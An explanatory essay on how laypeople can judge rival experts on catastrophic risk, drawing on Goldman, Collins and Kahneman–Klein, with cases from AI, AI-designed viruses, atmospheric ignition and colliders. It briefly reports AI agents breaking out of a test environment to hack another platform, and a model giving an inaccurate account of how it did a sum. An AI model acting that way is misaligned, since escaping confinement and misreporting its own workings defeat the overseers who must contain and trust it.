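# Who is qualified to judge catastrophic technological risk: expertise across disciplines and the comparison with pandemics

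## The dispute, and what makes someone an expert

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology leads to death or grave harm on a very large scale. Writers on the subject call it an existential risk if it threatens human extinction or permanent collapse. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Most citizens and officials cannot assess these dangers themselves, so they depend on people who claim to know. Those people disagree about how large the dangers are and who is competent to estimate them. Some give most weight to the engineers and scientists who build the technology. Others prefer forecasters with good records or specialists in the harm it might do, such as epidemiologists.

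### Huang, Hinton and the 2023 statement

On 23 September 2026 the *New York Times* published a podcast interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about warnings from AI pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. When Klein raised this estimate, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" and that a prediction does not become scientific just because a scientist makes it, according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*. He said of people who forecast doom, "Their track record is horrible." Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang also called Hinton's statements irresponsible and brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which had turned out wrong.

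Much of Huang's conversation with Klein concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huang treated it as two engineering problems, isolating agents during tests and telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. Huang thought that laboratories that cannot contain their experiments should shut down, and that outside auditors should check laboratories' safety. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, describes Huang as accepting that risks exist while refusing to mystify them. Klein kept returning to what engineering might not cover, asking whether laboratories themselves can tell if a system is safe, whether a company can slow down when its competitors do not, and whether AI that improves itself would still fall within ordinary software practice. Klein cited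 a letter from more than 1,300 laboratory employees, who wrote that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone, but Huang rejected that premise.

People who build AI, or the machines it runs on, were on both sides of the dispute. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about risks to humanity while Huang dismissed those risks.

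In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, had released a similar warning, a single sentence for public signature. Its *Statement on AI Risk* calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and describes no mechanism. Hinton signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center sorted the signatories under two headings, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second included the climate scientist Alan Robock, the cryptographer Martin Hellman, Bill Gates, and Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, economists, pandemic scientists and nuclear scientists among the supporters, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

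Two days before the Klein interview appeared, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quoted Huang as putting the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Huang and the signatories cannot both be right, and a reader with no technical training has to decide how much weight to give each.

### What a judgement of catastrophic risk contains

Scribner reports Hinton's 10–20% as the probability of societal collapse. NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임* (2026), a Korean report on the same interview, gives it as the probability that AI wipes out humanity. A society can collapse and leave most of its members alive, so these are different forecasts, and assessing them requires different knowledge.

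Once the event is defined, an estimate combines answers to four questions: what the technology can do, how that could cause harm, how far the harm would spread, and how well people would respond. Together the answers describe a causal chain, the sequence of events that must all happen for the technology to cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI model might help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous virus. Machine-learning engineers can measure how good the model's instructions are. Virologists can assess whether a beginner could follow them in a laboratory. Epidemiologists study how the virus would spread through a population, and public health officials and political scientists know something about whether governments would act in time and whether people would comply.

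In the language of probability, the chance of catastrophe by this route is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(harm, given capability) × P(wide spread, given harm) × P(failed response, given wide spread)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four values are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so their product is 0.015, or 1.5%. If virologists then show that the second value is 0.02, the product falls to 0.15%. An engineer who knew the first value exactly but guessed 0.2 for the second would have overestimated the product by a factor of ten. A virologist who misjudges what next year's models can do makes the same kind of error.

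The formula has three weaknesses. The total risk has to include every route to catastrophe, and there may be many, including some nobody has thought of. Multiplying many fractions also tends to produce a reassuringly small number, even when every fraction is made up. Finally, some routes don't fit existing disciplines well. For example, no established science covers how a capable AI system might escape human control, pursue its own ends and cause harm, in the way that virology covers infection.

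### Depending on other people's knowledge

If the chain runs through several disciplines, nobody knows all of it first-hand. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is normal, in science as well as outside it. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper in which 99 authors measured the lifetime of a subatomic particle. The work required more years and more specialities than any one physicist has, so each author knew the result partly by trusting the others. Hardwig concluded that it is often more rational to rely on someone better informed than to think a matter through oneself with worse evidence.

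Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reads Hardwig as holding that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily "blind", because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons and could not weigh them if given them. The same is true of scientists whenever they step outside their own work, and often within it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that one co-author typically cannot replicate another's part of a study, and that biologists rely on evolutionary theory without having special expertise in it. On a pandemic's likely death toll, then, Hinton and Huang have to rely on others, roughly as any attentive newspaper reader does.

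Goldman accepted that laypeople depend on experts but denied that their trust has to be blind. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have good grounds for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or that one expert has better reasons than a rival.

That argument needs a definition of an expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject, and fewer false ones, than the great majority of people. The expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms and be able to apply them to new questions. *What do experts know* points out that if experts were simply people with more true beliefs than most, they would include many undergraduates who have taken one chemistry course. A stricter percentile would exclude these students, and Goldman's requirement of a substantial number of true beliefs helps to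 do so. Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a rival family of definitions, on which an expert is someone who can help laypeople gain knowledge.

Goldman's distinction between the primary and secondary questions of a field matters more for catastrophes. Primary questions concern the world, while secondary questions concern the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is a primary question, and nobody can yet check an answer to it. For now, an outsider can establish only whether Hinton, or a critic of Hinton, is an expert on the narrower questions that make up the chain, and an expert in the weak sense on the overall question.

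### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to judge between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He had in mind disputes such as those before a jury, where the disputed event has usually already happened. When the event has never happened, some of this evidence loses much more of its value than the rest.

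An expert's arguments give a layperson moderately good evidence of expertise. Most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson cannot tell whether they are true, but some are exoteric, meaning that anyone can assess them. A layperson can also watch how two experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts in return, this suggests, though not conclusively, that the first knows more. Levy doubts that this sign is worth much, since well-prepared debaters can be expected to outperform genuine experts who lack debating skill, and there are many examples of this in the long public dispute over climate change.

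In the Huang interview, however, the central point is exoteric. Huang objects that no research yields a figure of 10%. Hinton largely agrees. Scribner reports that in August 2026 Hinton told CNN such estimates amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. A listener who knows nothing about neural networks can accept this, and can also see that evidence too thin to support 10% is too thin to support Huang's own figure of 0%, which is the more extreme claim.

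Agreement among experts is the evidence on which the 2023 statement relies, and Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory when it counts. Let H be a hypothesis and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. How far X's belief should move a listener depends on a ratio: the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if H were false. When Y agrees, the listener multiplies by a second ratio:

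P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y would follow X equally often whether H is true or false, this second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds whether Y follows X always or only 40% of the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X believes true hypotheses of this kind with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2, a ratio of 4. A listener who began at 10% should move to about 31% on hearing that X believes H. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the listener should move to 64%. Experts who merely echo X leave the listener at 31%, however many there are.

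A long list of signatories is weak evidence until one knows how its members came to their opinions. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the 2023 statement as OpenAI's chief scientist, took his doctorate under Hinton. Ian Goodfellow, another signatory, took his under Yoshua Bengio, who also signed. Either former student may have looked hard for flaws in his teacher's arguments, and Goldman counts critical agreement of that kind as partly independent. But Goldman also warns that two people in the same field very often share an influence, even when neither has persuaded the other. Signatories from outside computing look more independent, but they may lack the knowledge to judge AI for themselves. A climate scientist may know a good deal about how societies respond to slow disasters and have only Hinton's word for what AI can do. Levy adds that laypeople lack the detailed knowledge of a field needed to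 tell healthy deference from excessive deference. Separate experiments or witnesses could settle how independent opinions about a past event are, but for an unprecedented event the nearest substitute is for different people to test separate links of the chain.

In Goldman's analysis, credentials are also a form of agreement, because established authorities certify that a person has mastered the methods and facts they regard as basic. Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics is strong evidence that he understands how neural networks learn. But the prize committee did not examine him on the collapse of societies, and no university examines anyone on that subject the way medical schools examine surgeons. Huang is right that a scientist's prediction is not automatically scientific, but the same is true of a chief executive's prediction. Credentials also tend not to settle long disputes, because people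 on both sides have them. Levy recalls that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of those who cast doubt on climate science. In AI, Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, and has publicly rejected their warnings about extinction.

Interests are the easiest of the five to investigate, and this can be done before any catastrophe happens. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies with pharmaceutical sponsors. Nvidia's revenue comes from the AI boom, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* raises the question of whether Huang is right or "just talking his book". Hong reports that Huang, in turn, suspects AI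 leaders of ulterior motives in frightening the public, and Scribner reports that he thinks some of the talk is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms. Researchers who study AI risk also have an interest, since alarm attracts funding. Goldman describes this kind of bias, in which a whole field overstates its evidence to outsiders.

Statements that run against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The 1,300 employees who signed the letter Klein cited earn their living from the race they want to slow, although a sceptic could reply that a slowdown agreed among leading companies would protect those companies from newer rivals. A person's interests indicate which way their judgement may lean but not how far, and an interested party can still be right.

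Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, but an unprecedented catastrophe weakens this kind of evidence most. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it by looking up. A novice who sees an astronomer's predictions repeatedly come true can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something. A forecast of catastrophe can be checked like this only once the catastrophe has arrived, and nobody can ever see a forecast of extinction come true. Anyone alive to inspect the record will find that every past prediction of human extinction has failed, whether the risk was large or small.

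People therefore judge experts by their record on related predictions, as Huang did with Hinton's forecast about radiologists. NewsTomato reports Huang as saying that none of Hinton's predictions had come true. That goes too far, because Hinton spent decades arguing, against most colleagues, that neural networks would outperform other approaches to AI, and they did. The radiology forecast was mainly about how fast hospitals would replace people with software. Its failure is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's sense of timing where institutions have to change, but it is weaker evidence of how well Hinton understands the systems themselves. Even the record of past events can be disputed. Levy notes that some researchers have attributed more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, while others find that total mortality tends to fall in recessions, and nobody has resolved the conflict.

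Levy concludes that laypeople cannot use Goldman's list to settle a persistent dispute, because applying any item on it seriously takes the expertise the list was supposed to replace. In Levy's account, people who trust the right sources use the list well, but those who trust the wrong ones are just as sincere in using it. This objection is strong against counting experts or checking credentials, but weaker where a layperson can see an error directly, such as treating a lack of evidence as support for zero risk, or citing a prize for work on one link of the chain as authority over the rest.

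### Doing the work and understanding it

Goldman's list helps in comparing people who are already regarded as experts, but it leaves open what sort of contact with a field makes someone competent to judge its claims. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, drew a useful distinction between contributory and interactional expertise, set out at length in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training a model or culturing a virus. Interactional expertise is the ability to understand and discuss the field as its practitioners do, without being able to do the work. People acquire it through long immersion in the practitioners' conversation. Reading alone is not enough, because much of what practitioners know about which results and researchers to trust is never published.

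Collins had spent more than thirty years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as collisions of black holes. He tested the idea on himself in a study, published in 2006, that adapted Alan Turing's imitation game. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions about the field, including whether a laser detector could register a hypothetical wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Collins and a practising physicist answered separately, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist from the two sets of answers, which had no names on them. Seven could not decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

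A companion experiment supports the immersion explanation. In a similar test, colour-blind people, who have spent their lives hearing others talk about colour, could pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who have it, and they have not had the same lifelong exposure to conversation about it.

The result shows that a person can discuss a technical field to a specialist's standard without being able to build or run the apparatus. However, there were only nine judges, and the questions required verbal reasoning rather than calculation. Collins's judges also shared an idea of what a right answer looked like. Researchers on AI catastrophe have no such agreement about the larger question, and an outsider who learned to talk exactly like one group of them would pick up the group's mistakes along with its knowledge.

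The distinction still changes what one should ask of a judge. No one has contributory expertise in machine learning, virology, epidemiology and emergency government together, so anyone who pieces together the whole chain of events must rely on interactional expertise for most of it. This includes the builders, which is a problem for the view that only builders can judge. No one can spend thirty years in each field, but a person or a committee can aim to learn enough to follow the specialists' disputes and to notice when an assumption in one field contradicts a finding in another.

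### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often cannot fully explain their judgements. A firefighter may sense that a floor is about to collapse, or an AI researcher may sense that a line of development is dangerous. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the quick and accurate decisions of fire commanders, began with opposite views of such intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The environment must contain regular patterns, so that the cues an expert perceives are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

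Chess satisfies both conditions, and fighting house fires largely does too. Picking individual shares and predicting politics many years ahead satisfy neither, no matter how much experience a person has. Feedback can vary even within one profession. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of their actions, with radiologists, who get little feedback on whether their diagnoses were right.

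Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was known for recognising typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing hands in between, and so made the predictions come true by spreading the disease. In work on catastrophes the opposite distortion is more common, in which a warning leads people to take precautions that prevent the disaster, and so looks like a false alarm.

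Catastrophic risk meets neither condition well. The five widely recognised influenza or coronavirus pandemics since 1918 (1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020) differed greatly in severity and in the societies they struck, and a specialist might live through three in a career. There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed powers or an AI catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which applies as much to Huang's certainty as to a researcher's dread.

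Intuition can be much more reliable about single links of the chain, where experts get regular feedback. Engineers who attack a model's safeguards learn within minutes whether the attack worked. Virologists see within days whether a culture has grown, and epidemiologists watch an influenza season every winter. Their instincts about those matters deserve respect, but Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and do not always notice which are which. An engineer who has been right about a model's abilities many times may feel just as sure about how a government would behave in an emergency, despite having no comparable practice at judging that.

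### Calibration and the Brier score

Feedback is easiest to use when experts state their judgements as numbers. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so a single event that was given 70% and didn't happen doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

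A forecaster can also be well calibrated and nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

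| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a person believes that an event has probability q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Overstating or understating their confidence therefore worsens their score on average.

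The last two rows of the table show that as long as a catastrophe does not occur, the person who said 0% has the better score, even if 10% was the right estimate. If the true chance was 10%, the forecaster who said so could expect a score of 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 expected for the one who said zero. It would take well over a hundred comparable cases to tell that difference from luck, and a single unprecedented event has none. Researchers who compare forecasters therefore score them on questions that are resolved within months or a few years, and have to assume that skill on those questions carries over to the rare and distant ones.

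## Whether judging a technology's dangers requires being able to build it

Nobody has a forecasting record on catastrophes that have never happened, so people often go by what a speaker can make. Someone who has trained a large AI model or engineered a virus seems better placed to say what could go wrong with it than a journalist or an economist. The builder requirement is the strict form of this idea: only people able to build a technology are qualified to judge its dangers. As an argument it runs:

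1. A technology's dangers depend on how it works.
2. Only people who can build the technology know how it works.
3. Therefore only people who can build it can judge its dangers.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nobody can judge a danger without knowing how the technology works. The history of thalidomide counts against that. A German company sold the drug as a sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked it to severe limb defects in newborns. Neither doctor made drugs for a living or knew how this one caused the defects, and biochemists did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. But Lenz and McBride could count injured babies. Before a catastrophe, forecasters have no such cases and must rely much more on knowledge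 of the mechanism. The claim that judging a technology's dangers requires being able to build it is therefore more plausible for unprecedented dangers than for ordinary ones.

A technology's dangers depend on how it works, but also on who uses it and what defences exist against it. The same virus does far more harm in a population with no immunity than in one that has been exposed to it before.

The claim that only builders know how a technology works is weaker. An accident investigator may understand why aircraft crash better than the people who assemble them, and Collins learned to discuss gravitational-wave detectors to a physicist's standard without being able to run one. Who counts as a builder is also unclear. Chip designers, inventors of learning algorithms, engineers who run the training and companies that turn models into products each make part of an AI system, and hardly any could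 make the whole. If the requirement were applied strictly, almost nobody, including Huang, would be qualified to judge AI.

The claim that only people who can build a technology can judge its dangers is often confused with the claim that everyone who can build it can judge them. A single outsider who finds a real flaw in a safety argument refutes the first claim, and a single competent builder who badly misjudges a machine refutes the second. The builder requirement is only the first claim, but people who invoke it usually want listeners to accept the builder's verdict, and for that they need the second claim as well.

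### Smith and Wilke on AI-designed viruses

The claim that judging a technology's dangers requires being able to build it got its best modern statement in an argument about viruses. By the summer of 2026, researchers had used AI to create viruses new to science. According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, these viruses infect only bacteria and are more than 90% similar to existing ones, but the work raised the question of whether AI could one day make viruses deadlier than those in nature.

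In *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith imagined an angry teenager in 2029 who has no scientific training but has an AI model stripped of its safeguards. The model designs a set of viruses and finds an unlicensed laboratory to make them, the teenager releases them, and civilisation collapses within months. Smith estimated, "off the top of my head", that AI-enabled bioterrorism had about a 10% chance of bringing down civilisation and about a 30% chance of causing world-changing destruction.

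Smith listed five common reasons for calm and rejected them all: AI will produce vaccines in time, nature has never produced a doomsday virus, designing one is extremely hard, terrorists lack laboratory experience, and nobody has done it yet. Smith's answer on vaccines is mostly about logistics. Even if AI could design a vaccine within hours, people would still have to load doses onto trucks and persuade the public to queue for them. Distributing the COVID-19 vaccines took months after their makers knew how to produce them. An economist can judge these logistics as well as a virologist can, but is less qualified to judge whether anyone could design such a virus.

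Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a reply, which the approving blog post *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes at length. Wilke opened by asking why anyone should listen to him, and answered that "unlike Noah Smith, I have actually computationally designed viruses and other biological systems." He added that his job involves developing and evaluating AI systems that design proteins, and that he knows some virology. If building such systems makes someone an authority on this subject, Wilke has about as good a claim as anyone, because few people have worked on both the AI and the biology.

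The credential gives readers who cannot follow the biology some reason to trust Wilke's account of it, but it does not affect the quality of his arguments. Wilke concedes that somebody may eventually cause some harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people, as a fertiliser bomb in a busy shopping mall could. But he is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a worry for at least a few decades, and he gives three main reasons.

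Wilke's central argument is that viruses face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how easily they spread. Seasonal flu spreads easily between people and is usually mild, while bird flu causes more severe disease in people but spreads poorly among them. In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) point out that natural pathogens kill by accident in the course of reproducing, whereas a person could set out to make one that kills, which is a reason to doubt that the trade-off limits a designer. Evolution has never selected for killing as many people as possible, so the lack of a natural virus that does this is only modest evidence that nobody could make one. Seeing this gap in Wilke's argument required no laboratory skill.

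Wilke also argues that nobody has done the basic science needed to escape the trade-off, and that an AI model could not work it out without long and expensive experiments. This argument is harder for an outsider to answer, because someone who has spent years watching designed biological systems fail knows things about the difficulty that are not in any textbook. Smith and Naam point to laboratory tests in which OpenAI's general-purpose models designed working proteins, but a protein that works in a test is much simpler than a virus that spreads through a population.

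The third argument concerns epidemics. Wilke holds that the pandemic virus that kills the most people is much less lethal per infection than one might expect, because people with mild infections keep going about their lives and spread it. On this view, COVID-19 was already close to the worst case. The relevant experts here are epidemiologists, and being able to design a virus gives no special authority. The argument also relies on the trade-off between severity and spread. Smith's imagined viruses spread widely before anyone falls ill, so their severity would do little to slow them, and the dispute again depends on whether such viruses are biologically possible.

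The phrase "at least a few decades" is a forecast about AI, and experts have often been slow to see what AI would do in their own fields. Smith and Naam cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI proved it weeks later. Mathematics needs no laboratory, as they acknowledge, and biological experiments may slow AI down considerably. But Wilke's experience designing viruses is better evidence about today's obstacles than about how long they will last.

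Finally, Wilke suggests that fear of superviruses sells newsletter subscriptions, while handwashing and vaccination campaigns do not. Smith does charge for his newsletter, which is a fair reason to check his claims.

Limiting the debate to people who can build the technology would hardly narrow the range of opinion. Jason Kaelber is a structural virologist at Rutgers University whose laboratory works on virus design. *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026) presents the danger as real but not civilisation-ending, a more worried position than Wilke's. Kevin Esvelt, who engineers evolving biological systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more worried still. In a September 2026 post quoted by Smith and Naam, he asked colleagues to stop asserting with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. He was replying to Sam Rodriques, a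 bioengineer who had objected to talk of engineered pathogens as the end of the world.

Esvelt's reason applies to any debate among builders about misuse. A scientist who saw no route to catastrophe would say so freely, while a cautious scientist who saw one would keep quiet. The public therefore hears more from builders who see no danger than from those who do, and silence about methods is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But nobody can check a claim about what unnamed people are keeping to themselves. The virologist Angela Rasmussen makes a similar complaint in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), where she calls the "scenarios" popular in biosecurity a form of speculative fiction that people tend to offer when they have no evidence. Both complaints seem right, so an outsider cannot judge how dangerous a technology is by listening for who can describe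 a method of misusing it.

Some of the best evidence on whether anyone wants to use AI to make dangerous viruses comes from people who build neither viruses nor models but monitor how AI is used. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) begins with Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users concealed their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases do not show that any of the users could have succeeded, but they do show that the motive Smith describes is real.

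### The calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

Builders have a stronger case in nuclear physics. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to work out how to make a nuclear bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release energy, and if that energy set off further fusions, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and concluded that this would not happen.

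The question comes down to whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. A nitrogen nucleus contains seven protons, so two such nuclei repel each other strongly and fuse only at enormous temperatures. At those temperatures the gas also loses energy, because its fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes. The physicists expressed the comparison as a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

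If the factor is above 1, the gas cools and the reaction dies out. The fullest account of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to believe, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach. Even so, they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

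Hardly anyone outside the project could have done this. It required nuclear theory that perhaps a few dozen people had mastered and reaction data that the government kept secret. An outsider would probably not have thought of the danger. A historian or a general could have asked the physicists whether they were sure, but could not have checked the answer.

Yet in 1942 nobody could build a nuclear bomb. Bethe and Teller were qualified to assess the danger because they understood how nuclei fuse and how hot gases lose energy. Building the bomb also required separating uranium isotopes, shaping plutonium and timing explosive charges to within about a millionth of a second, but those skills didn't help anyone judge whether a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The episode therefore supports a narrower requirement than being able to build the technology, namely that somebody assessing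 the danger must have contributory expertise in the process that would do the harm. At Berkeley, the people with that expertise happened to be designing the bomb too. With an engineered virus, that process includes transmission through a population, and the person who understands transmission best may never have designed a virus.

The decision to proceed also required a judgment outside the physicists' expertise. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later disputed that the physicists had ever treated ignition as a matter of odds, and said they had found it impossible. If Compton did apply such a limit, he could not have derived it from nuclear theory, because calculations about nitrogen cannot show that a three-in-a-million risk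 to everyone alive is worth taking.

The weapon designers also sometimes got their physics wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first nuclear weapons, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were among the best in the world, the question was central to their field, and they had every reason to be careful, yet being able to build the bomb was not enough for them to judge how dangerous it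 was.

### What the makers of a trained model know

The Los Alamos designers had chosen every component of their bomb and could say what each was for. Developers of modern AI models know less about what they have made, because they train the models rather than design them part by part. They choose the general structure of a neural network, gather a vast amount of text and other data, and set a measure of success, such as how well the network predicts the next word. A program then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, in a huge number of tiny steps, each in the direction that slightly improves the result. No engineer picks the value of any parameter or decides which ones will store the rules of French grammar. Developers then use the same method to train the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, rewarding good behaviour without specifying what should produce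 it inside the network.

The makers of a model therefore know the training procedure better than the mechanism it produces. To learn how the finished model works, they have to study it, somewhat as biologists study an animal. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer incorrectly described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Nobody at Anthropic had designed the method it actually used. If it takes research to find out how a model does a simple sum, having trained the model is not enough for its makers to know how it would behave with great power and little supervision.

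The argument that only people who can build a technology can judge its dangers is weaker for AI. If people are qualified to judge a technology because they understand how it works, then AI's builders are only partly qualified. Huang's view that AI safety is ordinary engineering depends on engineers being able to specify what a system will do, but OpenAI's engineers presumably did not intend their agents to break out of a test environment and hack another company.

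The same limit applies to builders who give warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In his resignation message, quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for current AI, defended Coxon against attacks on his character and rejected the description of him as an entry-level employee in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus accepted him as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but considered other parts of the warning speculative or outside his expertise.

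Marcus's division is sensible, and it applies equally well to builders who offer reassurance. A reader can accept Coxon's report that many insiders are afraid and still ask what their fear is based on.

Builders still have much better access to information than outsiders. They see models months before the public does, along with the results of internal tests and failures that a company may not want to publicise. An outsider without that information can easily be out of date. When outsiders judge AI badly because they lack access, the remedy is to share the information with independent evaluators, which a company can do in an afternoon, while a skill takes years to acquire.

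### How outsiders checked the safety of particle colliders

Particle physics offers a more direct test of whether people who cannot build a machine can help judge its safety. Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva began operating, critics worried that the collisions might destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists studied these possibilities and found the danger negligible.

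Ord and colleagues, who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not attempt to redo the physics. They asked what a very small probability in a safety report means. If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and its authors may have made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

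P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. A reader also needs P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A), the risk in that case. Suppose that the report gives one in a billion, that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if this one did. The total is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000000101

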